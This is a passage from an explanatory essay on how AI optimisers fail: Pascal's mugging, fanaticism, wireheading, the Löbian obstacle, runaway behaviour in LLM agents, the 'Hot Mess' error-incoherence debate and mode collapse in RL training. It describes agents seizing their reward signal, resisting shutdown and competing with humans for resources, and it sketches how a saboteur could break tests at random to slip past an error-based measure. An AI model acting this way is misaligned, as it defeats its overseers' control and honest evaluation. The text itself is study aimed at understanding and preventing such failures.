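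*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that an agent with very open-minded beliefs cannot avoid these sums. The agent gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, as does AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser. Longer programs typically get lower probabilities, but a slightly longer program can describe a vastly larger number. For example, 9^9 is about 387 million, while 9^9^9 has about 370 million digits. De Blanc shows that if utility is computable, unbounded and dependent on what the agent perceives, then utility multiplied by probability is at least 1 in infinitely many environments. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, so the agent has no way to choose between policies. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*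 (de Blanc, 2007), shows that for computable utility functions the sums converge if and only if utility is bounded.

Other ways to avoid the problem are to consider fewer environments or to use a utility function that no program can compute. In practice, designers often bound the total reward without thinking about this problem. For example, if rewards cannot exceed 1 per step and each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the total cannot exceed 100.

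### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Unbounded utility can lead an agent astray even when all the sums are finite. Yudkowsky described one such case in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with something much better. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a prize large enough to make the deal worthwhile. If Pascal gives the promise one chance in 10²⁰, any prize worth more than 10²⁰ wallets is enough, and the mugger can try again the next day. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability should shrink as the number of people at stake grows, since few people can affect so many others. Yudkowsky replied that an agent reasoning this way would refuse to believe it could affect that many people even when the evidence was overwhelming.

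Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty does not depend on expected utility. They imagine a dying person with a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to swap the ticket for one that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but it works with a probability below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night. Anyone judging such trades has to refuse some enormous improvement to avoid a slight extra risk (timidity), give up any sure thing for a minute chance of something bigger (recklessness), or have preferences that are not transitive. For an expected-value maximiser, recklessness amounts to valuing the good in question without an upper limit.

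An AI with a reckless objective could destroy itself by gambling. Suppose it can repeatedly stake everything it has on a bet that doubles its holdings with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses them all. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so it never chooses to stop. After 20 rounds the expected value is up by almost half, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 700,000. Cross and colleagues had to exclude a similar process from their definition of an optimiser. That process puts nearly all the probability on worthless states and a shrinking remainder on ever better ones, and the expected value keeps rising. This cannot happen if values are bounded. The AI's collapse protects only what it did not stake, and an AI that controlled a power grid or a country could stake that too.

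Some philosophers think an ideally rational agent should take such gambles. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems fanatical, even more so if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

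Wilkinson's stronger argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences, such as making today's choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. The bounded utility function 1 − 1/(n + 1) illustrates this, with n now counting good lives. Suppose one option creates one good life for certain and the other has a 50% chance of creating three. If no other lives exist, the certain option scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. If a thousand good lives already exist elsewhere, the gamble scores slightly higher. The ranking therefore depends on people whom neither option affects.

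In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) reject Wilkinson's conclusion and argue that attitudes to risk may reasonably depend on the stakes. The dispute is about what is rational, so it does not settle what developers should build. A bounded AI that occasionally gave odd weight to events in ancient Egypt would usually be safer than a reckless one.

A bounded objective doesn't stop an agent from going to extremes, though. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world is already close to the maximum possible value, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A bounded maximiser may therefore give up helping everyone in that likely case to help a few people in the unlikely case that the past was horrible. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips spends its resources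 on remote possibilities for the same reason.

### Taking over the reward signal

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its objective as a stream of rewards, and controlling that stream might be easier for a capable agent than earning the rewards. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them. They argued that agents seeking reward, a particular goal or accurate predictions would all use the box, because they judge their success by their inputs. An agent that seeks knowledge would leave the box alone, since inputs it has written itself would teach it nothing.

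Ring and Orseau considered a reward-seeking agent whose code is part of the world, so that something could alter or delete it. They concluded that, under reasonable conditions, the agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive, rather than sitting still and leaving people alone once its reward is stuck at the maximum.

An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows how much survival can matter to such an agent. A safe action gives a reward of 1 per step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that everything ends before the agent receives the reward. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent plays safe even though the safe reward is half as large.

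The preference reverses if rewards are negative. If we subtract 3 from every reward in the example, the safe action gives a reward of −2 and the risky one gives −1. Playing safe then has a value of −2 and taking the risk has a value of −1/3, because an agent that no longer exists receives zero, which is better than anything it could earn. Researchers have studied such suicidal behaviour in AIXI-like agents with negative rewards. It would be a true halt, and perhaps a quick one. But an agent that had seized its reward signal would presumably set the reward above zero if the signal allowed it, and would then want to survive.

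Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, explain how an agent could discover this option. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. From its experience, the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test this by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward matches the paper rather than the box, the agent learns that it can get reward by controlling what the camera sees. It then has a reason to keep people away from the camera, and it could always make interference a little less likely by using more energy on defences, which would put it in competition with humans for energy. Wyeth and Hutter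 cite Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the view that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it.

How much effort the agent would put into defence depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 a day until someone switches it off, which has a 1% chance of happening each day. It can expect about 100 days of reward. Defences that cut the risk to 0.1% would raise this to about 1,000 days, which could justify drastic measures. If the agent valued each day's reward 10% less than the previous day's, the same defences would raise its expected total only from 9.2 to 9.9.

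The argument assumes that the agent plans, loses little by experimenting, has no strong built-in preference for the designers' interpretation of the reward, and can outwit people who try to stop it. It also assumes that the agent has reward as its goal, which training with rewards does not guarantee. If these assumptions hold, the result is a stable degenerate state, because the original task no longer matters to the agent. Its surroundings would be safe only if it were short-sighted or too weak to defend itself.

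### Goals that conflict

An agent with contradictory numerical objectives does not seize up. People may expect it to because, in classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. But if an agent is rewarded equally for making more paperclips and for making fewer, its utility is n − n = 0 whatever it does, so it is indifferent. If one reward is twice as large as the other, it pursues the larger one. Conflict is more wasteful when separate parts of a system each pursue their own target. A heater set to 22 degrees and a cooler set to 18 will keep working against each other while they have power.

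Philosophers have mostly studied preferences that run in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay one coin for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A and 300 coins, three swaps bring it back to A with 297 coins, and 300 swaps leave it with A and no money. Philosophers call this a money pump.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving agent would notice losses like these and repair its preferences until they fitted a single utility function. If so, inconsistency would be no protection, because removing it would make the agent a more effective optimiser.

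But a money pump needs someone to operate it, and an agent that thinks ahead can see where the swaps lead and decline them. It is also unclear how the agent should repair its preferences. In the example, reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle, but the agent's favourite becomes A, B or C depending on which one it reverses, and its present preferences give it no basis for choosing.

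The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a related objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). An agent may have gaps in its preferences, so that it neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. No single utility function can represent such preferences. The agent can still avoid being exploited if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so the risk of loss does not force it to fill the gaps.

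Training would probably remove the inconsistencies that regularly reduce an agent's reward and leave most of the others. Those that remain could make the agent behave erratically in unusual situations, or let a hostile person drain its resources. But these inconsistencies would not reliably stop the agent, and one that switches back and forth between two large projects may do more damage than one that sticks to either.

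### Successors, proofs and Gödel

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it tries to build a successor that works the same way to handle situations the original cannot foresee. To approve the design, it must prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this. If a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can already prove S. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that statement for every S.

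Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but that successor can approve only an even weaker one, and after enough generations the proof systems are too weak to be useful. The obstacle would make the agent stop improving itself, but it could continue indefinitely as it is, doing whatever it can already prove safe.

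Simply telling the agent to trust its own proofs leads to the procrastination paradox. An agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button, no matter when. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will act only if it can prove that the button will be pressed at some point. Because today's agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that it can safely leave the job until tomorrow. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Unlike Wyeth and Hutter's agent, which puts off acting because each day's delay slightly increases its reward, this agent gains nothing from waiting. A deadline would solve the problem, because on the last day there is no later agent to rely on.

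Both problems depend on the demand for proof. Engineers accept new software after testing it, and language-model agents choose their next action without proving anything. Garrabrant and colleagues showed in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can learn to largely trust its own future judgements. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants mathematical certainty about a self-improving AI, but it may not stop an AI whose developers accept less certainty.

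Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems do not doom AI either, though people sometimes conclude from them that a sufficiently advanced machine must run into a paradox and break down. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with computable rules and enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, and that it cannot prove its own consistency. The theorems limit what a system can prove, but a machine can act without proving anything about itself. A chess program, for example, can choose a move without proving that arithmetic is consistent.

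The Gödel machine, a design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a good test case for the effects of incompleteness because it relies on proofs. It rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the new code would earn more utility. Incompleteness means that some real improvements have no proof, so the machine misses them, but it keeps running its current code and does not crash. A badly written program could hang while searching for a proof that doesn't exist, but a time limit prevents this. Ordinary neural networks do not derive their outputs from axioms, and they can still work while holding contradictory beliefs.

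### Using up what the objective depends on

An optimiser can also destroy something it needs. A fishery makes a simple example. Let S be the number of fish in a lake that can support 1,000, and suppose that the stock grows each year by

0.2 · S · (1 − S/1,000).

Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or when the lake is nearly full. It is fastest at S = 500, where the lake produces 50 new fish a year. A machine that takes 50 a year can continue for ever if it starts with a full lake. If it takes 60, the catch exceeds the growth at every stock level. The catches look normal for decades because the machine is drawing down the original stock, but after about 50 years the lake is empty.

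A maximiser with an accurate model of the lake might not make this mistake. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that the outcome depends on how the harvester's discount rate compares with the growth rate of the stock. If future fish count 5% less for each year of delay, and fishing itself costs nothing, the best plan is to take 625 fish at once and then about 47 a year. This is worth about 1,560 fish in today's terms, compared with 1,000 for emptying the lake immediately. At a discount rate of 20% or more, emptying the lake is the best plan. In that case the objective does not really defeat itself, since emptying the lake is the best way to achieve it.

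So a machine that defeats itself by exhausting a resource must either be mistaken about the resource or be competing for it. When several machines fish the same lake, one that holds back mainly leaves more fish for the others, so each may have a reason to overfish even if all are patient. A recommender system that wears out its users' attention could be making the same mistake as the machine that takes 60 fish. In model collapse, AI systems trained on their own output lose some of the variety in the data they depend on.

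When the fish run out, the machine either stops or looks for another lake. By then it has already damaged its surroundings. Even a machine that plans for the long term protects the lake only as long as it needs the fish. If it found a more efficient substitute, nothing in its objective would stop it from draining the lake to use the water for something else.

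## What AI agents do when they run for a long time

A language-model agent that runs for a long time might behave like a paperclip maximiser and push one quantity ever higher, or it might lose track of its task and act erratically. Researchers have seen both, but have drawn almost opposite conclusions about which to expect from future systems, partly because they measure failure differently.

### Runaway behaviour in simple tasks

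Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can hold a quantity steady, or balance two goals, over many steps. They used two small models that are now several generations old, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps. At each step the model received the current state and its latest reward, and replied with the amount it wanted to harvest or eat. It could also see its own earlier replies. There were four tasks:

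- In the sustainability task, the model harvests potatoes. The more it leaves, the more regrow, up to a limit, and the instructions ask it to keep its harvests fairly even.
- In the single-target task, the model eats to keep an internal level close to a target while random fluctuations push the level up and down. The reward falls if the level strays outside a small range.
- The two-target task is the same, but with two independent levels, each with a target of 100. Food is unlimited. If a level is too high, the model can only wait for it to come down.
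- In the diminishing-returns task, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two resources. The more it has of a resource, the less reward it gets for another unit, so it does best by keeping the totals roughly equal.

The rewards matched the stated goals, so a badly chosen proxy cannot explain what went wrong.

Both models mostly succeeded with a single target but did less well at sustainability. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini harvested too little. Late in one run, with the stock at its maximum of 20, GPT-4o mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4. The stock returned to 20 even after a harvest of 4, so the model could have taken 4 every time for a larger and steadier yield.

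The runaway behaviour appeared when there were two goals. In one GPT-4o mini run, the model kept the first level close to 100 but began to overeat for the second. From step 31 it ate 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and it kept adding 5, with a few interruptions, until it was eating 325 at a time. The second level finished 10,978 above its target. In another run, the model coped for about 40 steps before it began to overeat, and finished 227 above target. In a third, it sensibly waited while an excess of 48 shrank to 31, but then started eating again and finished 131 above target.

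In one run of the diminishing-returns task, Claude 3.5 Haiku started by splitting ten units fairly evenly between two resources. It then moved from a 6–4 split to 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1, and from step 11 it put all ten units into the first resource. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154, when an even balance would have given 615 each. If the reward grew with the logarithm of each total, for example, another unit of the second resource would have been worth seven times as much as another unit of the first. Performance improved when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence telling the model that balancing the resources earns more reward. Even with this hint, GPT-4o mini ended one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

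It is hard to say how common these failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose print only selected runs to illustrate types of failure and give no aggregate scores, although they link to the raw logs. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a blog post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Gupta say that some runs went well to the end, but that a model that goes wrong usually does not recover. A February 2026 revision of the paper still covers only the two original models, so it does not show whether current models behave the same way.

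Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest four possible explanations:

- The model may increasingly copy its own recent actions instead of following the instructions.
- It may fall back on an assumption, common in reinforcement learning, that more is always better.
- Developers may have trained it on a simple sum of separate rewards, which favours putting everything into one goal.
- A long, repetitive task may shift its internal activations towards more extreme or erratic behaviour. They compare this, with some caution, to boredom or fatigue in people.

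The numbers in the worst run fit copying a pattern better than maximising. Food was unlimited, so a model maximising the level could have eaten a million units at once. Instead, the model in this run ate 5 more units each time, as if continuing a sequence of numbers. It ate 80 units for the second level at step 45, fed the first level at step 46, and resumed with 85 units for the second at step 47. The drift from a 6–4 split to 10–0 is also a regular sequence, but a maximiser would have ended at 10–0 too, because 10 was the most it could take.

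This explanation would be easy to test. As Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out, the tasks do not require the message history, because each new message contains the current state. If deleting the history in the middle of a runaway sequence made the model return to sensible amounts, copying would be the likely cause. That would call for a different remedy, but the danger would remain largely the same, since a model that mindlessly continues a sequence could still do great harm if it were setting the dose of a drug.

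### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is bias² plus variance. If bias² is 0.02 and the variance is 0.06, the error is 0.08 and the error-incoherence is 0.75, so three quarters of the error comes from inconsistency between attempts.

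The measure is easiest to understand in the coding experiments, where Hägele and colleagues checked each attempt with unit tests, small programs that each check one thing the code should do. Suppose a model passes a test in a fraction p of its attempts. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. Error-incoherence for a single test is the variance divided by this total, which equals p, the pass rate. A model that fails once in ten attempts scores 0.9, and one that fails nine times in ten scores 0.1. A test that the model never passes adds only to the bias, whether the model was pursuing some other goal or lacked the skill.

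Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. To compare model sizes, they used the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), 5,700 general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and 500 repairs to real software (SWE-bench). They also asked the models about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

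Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the coding tasks, with the number of actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time.

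The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. Separately, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

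In theory, averaging six independent answers divides the variance by six. In the example above, this would reduce the variance from 0.06 to 0.01, the total error from 0.08 to 0.03, and the error-incoherence from three quarters to one third. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and found that variance did fall in this way, while bias stayed the same. But an agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment can't average that action with five alternatives.

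Telling a model to reason for longer also reduced error-incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the increase when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that a language model is not naturally an optimiser and has to be trained to act as one. They say that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which roughly means that a system picked at random would almost never do this.

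### What error-incoherence leaves out

The paper drew strong criticism on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the user RobertM, points out that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero among all possible systems, yet developers have built them. Nobody picks AI systems at random, and companies are working hard to build agents that can pursue difficult goals for a long time.

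RobertM also objects that the measure ignores the size of the total error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, but it would be extremely competent, and its goals could still be harmful. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. One of the paper's authors replied that a model whose errors are mostly variance would still be safer, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time.

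The measure is also doubtful as evidence of an AI's goals. The small networks that imitated an optimiser had a high bias because they lacked ability, and RobertM argues that this is no guide to an AI that can do what its developers want but is inclined not to. The same author replied that a deceptive AI with a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. That is true only if the researchers measure the outcome the AI cares about. For example, an agent that wants to sabotage a piece of software could break one of its ten unit tests, chosen at random, on every attempt. Each test would then pass nine times out of ten, and the error-incoherence would be 0.9, although the agent had the same goal all along.

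In another reply, posted under RobertM's criticism, the authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

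*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the explanation for that effect. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model wrote them, so the variation would be a property of the question. The results on reasoning budgets partly support this objection. When the researchers made the models reason for longer, error-incoherence mostly fell a little, but we would expect it to rise if length itself caused the inconsistency. The correlation would still be useful for predicting how agents fail on long tasks, but shortening their reasoning might not help.

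The experiments also leave out the problem that Goodhart's law describes. Every task that was scored for bias had a clear target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests to pass, so pursuing the measured objective was the same as doing what the researchers wanted. Hägele and colleagues recognise this, and divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what its developers intended. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink as models improve, and they worry that a badly specified objective would then account for most of the error. They therefore advise paying more attention to faulty training objectives and to reward hacking, in which a system finds unintended ways to score well.

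Much of the runaway behaviour in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's experiments would count as inconsistency if measured by error-incoherence. The three GPT-4o mini runs described above ended 227, 10,978 and 131 above the target. Treated as a sample, they have an average excess of about 3,779, so bias² is about 14.3 million. The average squared error is about 40.2 million, which leaves 25.9 million for the variance and gives an error-incoherence of 0.64. All three runs overshot the target, but most of the error counts as variance because they overshot it by such different amounts. Three hand-picked runs don't establish how the model behaves in general, but they show that a high error-incoherence is compatible with runaway behaviour.

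### Agents that run for weeks

A hundred steps is not long for an agent. In 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Pihlakas and colleagues cite it as related evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs by misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or falling into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's working memory filled up. The models in *BioBlue* also went wrong long before their memory was full.

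Newer models still vary a great deal between runs. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays real news, market data and social-media posts from after March 2026 to agents on a simulated clock. Its eight tasks last for weeks of simulated time and include delivering a daily digest, maintaining a portfolio of forecasts, and warning of news before a prediction market reacts to it. The agent has to decide when to act, because simulated events continue whether or not it does anything.

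Jin and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen3.7-plus, with three ways for an agent to schedule its work: sleeping for a chosen time, writing a program that watches for events, or setting up a timetable. They compared how much scores varied between models, between scheduling methods, and between repeated runs of the same combination. Among the five strongest of these models, repeated runs accounted for the largest share of the variation on every task. These figures are rough because each combination was run only three to six times. The study also left out stronger models because running them for simulated weeks cost too much.

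In some failures, the agent seems to have lost its instructions. On the daily digest task, an agent based on Claude Haiku worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks and then tried to deliver all the remaining digests on the last day. Other agents stuck to a bad plan they had made at the start. In a task to predict which Reddit posts would become popular, agents that scheduled their own sleep usually chose an interval early and barely changed it. A Qwen3.7-plus run that woke every twelve hours scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs that woke every six hours. In another Qwen run, the agent woke on schedule but did nothing each time.

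The same model produced widely different results across runs, but within the twelve-hour run the agent followed a fixed policy for weeks. Hägele and colleagues measured only differences between runs, so their results cannot show whether an agent's errors within a single run all go in the same direction. For a company that deploys one agent for a month, that may matter more than how much runs differ.

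In ReLiveGym, the behaviour closest to the runaway potato-eating came from agents that managed a portfolio of forecasts on a timetable. They woke more often than the other agents and repeatedly moved their predictions towards 0% or 100%, and many of these confident forecasts were wrong. The drift had a natural limit because a probability cannot go beyond those values.

Jin and colleagues also tried starting three agents at once, accepting each day's output only from the one that had done best so far, and dropping the weaker agents early. When the agents scheduled their own sleep, this raised GPT-5.6-luna's score on the Reddit task from 43.3 to 49.2 and Qwen3.7-plus's from 23.9 to 32.1. This method cost about 1.6 times as much on average. It did not reliably help with early warnings of news, where agents did not show the same tendency to settle on a bad plan at the start.

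### Telling the two apart in a log

The log of a single failed run can show whether the agent's errors have a direction. In the worst of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's runs, the same level moves further above its target for about 70 steps, even though the model's input shows the size of the gap. If the agent had become erratic instead, the log should show the level wandering up and down, or the agent turning to something unrelated to the task. Finding out whether the agent would make the same errors again requires rerunning it from the same starting point, preferably many times.

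A steady direction does not prove that the agent is trying to maximise anything. It could be copying its own earlier actions, or repeating a mistake because it has forgotten an instruction. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes experiments that could help identify why an agent failed. One is to repeat the relevant goal or safety information just before the decision that went wrong. If the agent then behaves well, it had probably lost track of that information. Another is to give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information before a risky step, which would show whether it failed because it had not checked. Failures that persist after both changes would suggest a problem with the agent's values. The post predicts that these will be rare and that most failures will come from lost information, but it reports no results.

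We can combine these ideas with the test of deleting the history. The table shows what we might expect after each change if the agent keeps its original task and the current state.

| Change to the run | If the agent is maximising a quantity | If it is copying its own actions | If it has lost track of its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete its earlier actions | It carries on increasing the quantity | It returns to sensible amounts | It may improve, because the instructions are easier to find |
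| Repeat the instructions before the next action | Little changes | The pattern may continue | It returns to the task |
| Allow much larger actions | It takes much more at once | It continues the same sequence | There is no consistent effect |
| Block its usual action | It looks for another way to raise the quantity | It repeats the blocked action | It may do something unrelated |

The predictions are not certain. For example, if an agent adopted a goal during the run, deleting the history could remove the goal along with the pattern. Blocking the usual action is probably the most informative test, because finding another way to the same result requires planning, not just copying. Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not block their models' actions, so we cannot tell from their logs whether either model would have tried another way.

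## Why a maximiser repeats a single pattern

In *BioBlue*, Claude 3.5 Haiku mistakenly gave all its units to one of two resources. With a different objective, that would have been the best choice. "Tiling the universe", the prediction that a powerful maximiser would cover everything it can reach with copies of one pattern, assumes an objective of that kind, which is best met by putting everything into one option.

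### The best use of one unit

Suppose that total value is the sum of what each unit of resource contributes, and that no unit's contribution depends on how the others are used. Then the best use of one unit is the best use of every unit. Take 100 units and two possible uses, A and B, worth 1.00 and 0.99 per unit. Giving everything to A yields 100, and an even split yields 99.5. Every unit moved from A to B loses 0.01, so a maximiser gives B nothing, although B is almost as good. Economists call this a corner solution because it lies at the edge of the range of possible splits.

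The result changes if each use has diminishing returns. Let x and y be the units given to A and B, and let value be 1.00·ln x + 0.99·ln y. Another unit of A adds about 1.00/x, and another unit of B adds about 0.99/y. The best split makes these two gains equal, which gives A 50.25 units and B 49.75.

In a third case, the two goods are complementary, meaning each is useless without the other, like locks and keys. If value is the smaller of 1.00x and 0.99y, B gets slightly more than A because it takes more of B to match A. The last column of the table shows what happens if B improves a little.

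| Value of the whole | Units for A and B | If B's figure rises to 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum: 1.00x + 0.99y | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 |
| Diminishing returns: 1.00·ln x + 0.99·ln y | 50.25 and 49.75 | 49.75 and 50.25 |
| Complementary: the smaller of 1.00x and 0.99y | 49.75 and 50.25 | 50.25 and 49.75 |

With the simple sum, a 2% change in the value of B moves all 100 units, while in the other two cases it moves half a unit.

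Diminishing returns preserve variety only if they apply to each use separately. Suppose use A gets x resources, use B gets y, and the value is ln(1.00x + 0.99y). Each extra unit adds less value than the last, but A still gets everything, because the logarithm does not change which total is largest. Similarly, the bounded utility 1 − 1/(n + 1) still rises with the number of paperclips n, so a maximiser would still put everything into making paperclips.

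The outcome also depends on the area over which returns diminish. Suppose each planet has 100 units, returns diminish within a planet, and the values of planets add up. The best planet is then a nearly even mixture of A and B, and the maximiser makes every planet like that. It still repeats a single pattern, though a larger and more interesting one.

Many theories of what makes a population good imply that, for a fixed amount of resources, no population is better than one made up only of identical replicas of a small number of beings. Forethought's *The Saturation View* calls this the Monoculture Recommendation.

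### The same concentration in training

Something similar can happen to the answers of a language model in reinforcement learning, with probability in place of matter. Let p be the model's base distribution, q the distribution after training, and R(y) the reward for answer y. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, so that training maximises

average of R(y) over answers from q − β · KL(q ‖ p),

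where β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define

q\*(y) = p(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives R(y) = β·ln(q\*(y)/p(y)) + β·ln Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into β·ln Z − β·KL(q ‖ q\*). The first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best q is therefore q\*. This is the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway example, with k = 1/β.

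For any two answers, Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

q\*(a)/q\*(b) = p(a)/p(b) · e^((R(a) − R(b))/β).

If A and B are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the trained model gives them these probabilities:

| Penalty strength β | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 49.75% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

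As the penalty shrinks, the model goes from splitting its probability almost evenly between solutions to putting it all on one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that a penalty strength of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution. The objective is highest when the model gives a single answer, so the model has not failed to learn.

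When two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and they keep their original ratio at any β. If the base model gives one correct answer nine times as often as another, so does the best trained model. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of lost variety, because weakening the penalty does not make rare good answers more likely relative to equally rewarded common ones. But a weaker penalty does not make the common answers more dominant either. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this with 100 possible actions, of which two separate groups earned the same reward. A standard training method covered both groups at every positive penalty strength they tried.

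Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that, without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores exactly as well as one that gives each correct answer equally often. Which model a developer gets depends on how training proceeds.

### Why one of several equal answers wins

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training tends to end with one winner even among equally rewarded outcomes. In their simplified model, each outcome has an adjustable score z, and its probability p is proportional to e^z. Its advantage a is its reward minus the average reward. Training raises the score of outcome i at the rate pᵢ·aᵢ, so for two outcomes

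rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The factor p appears because the model learns about an outcome only when it produces that outcome. More likely outcomes therefore get more learning signal, which makes them even more likely.

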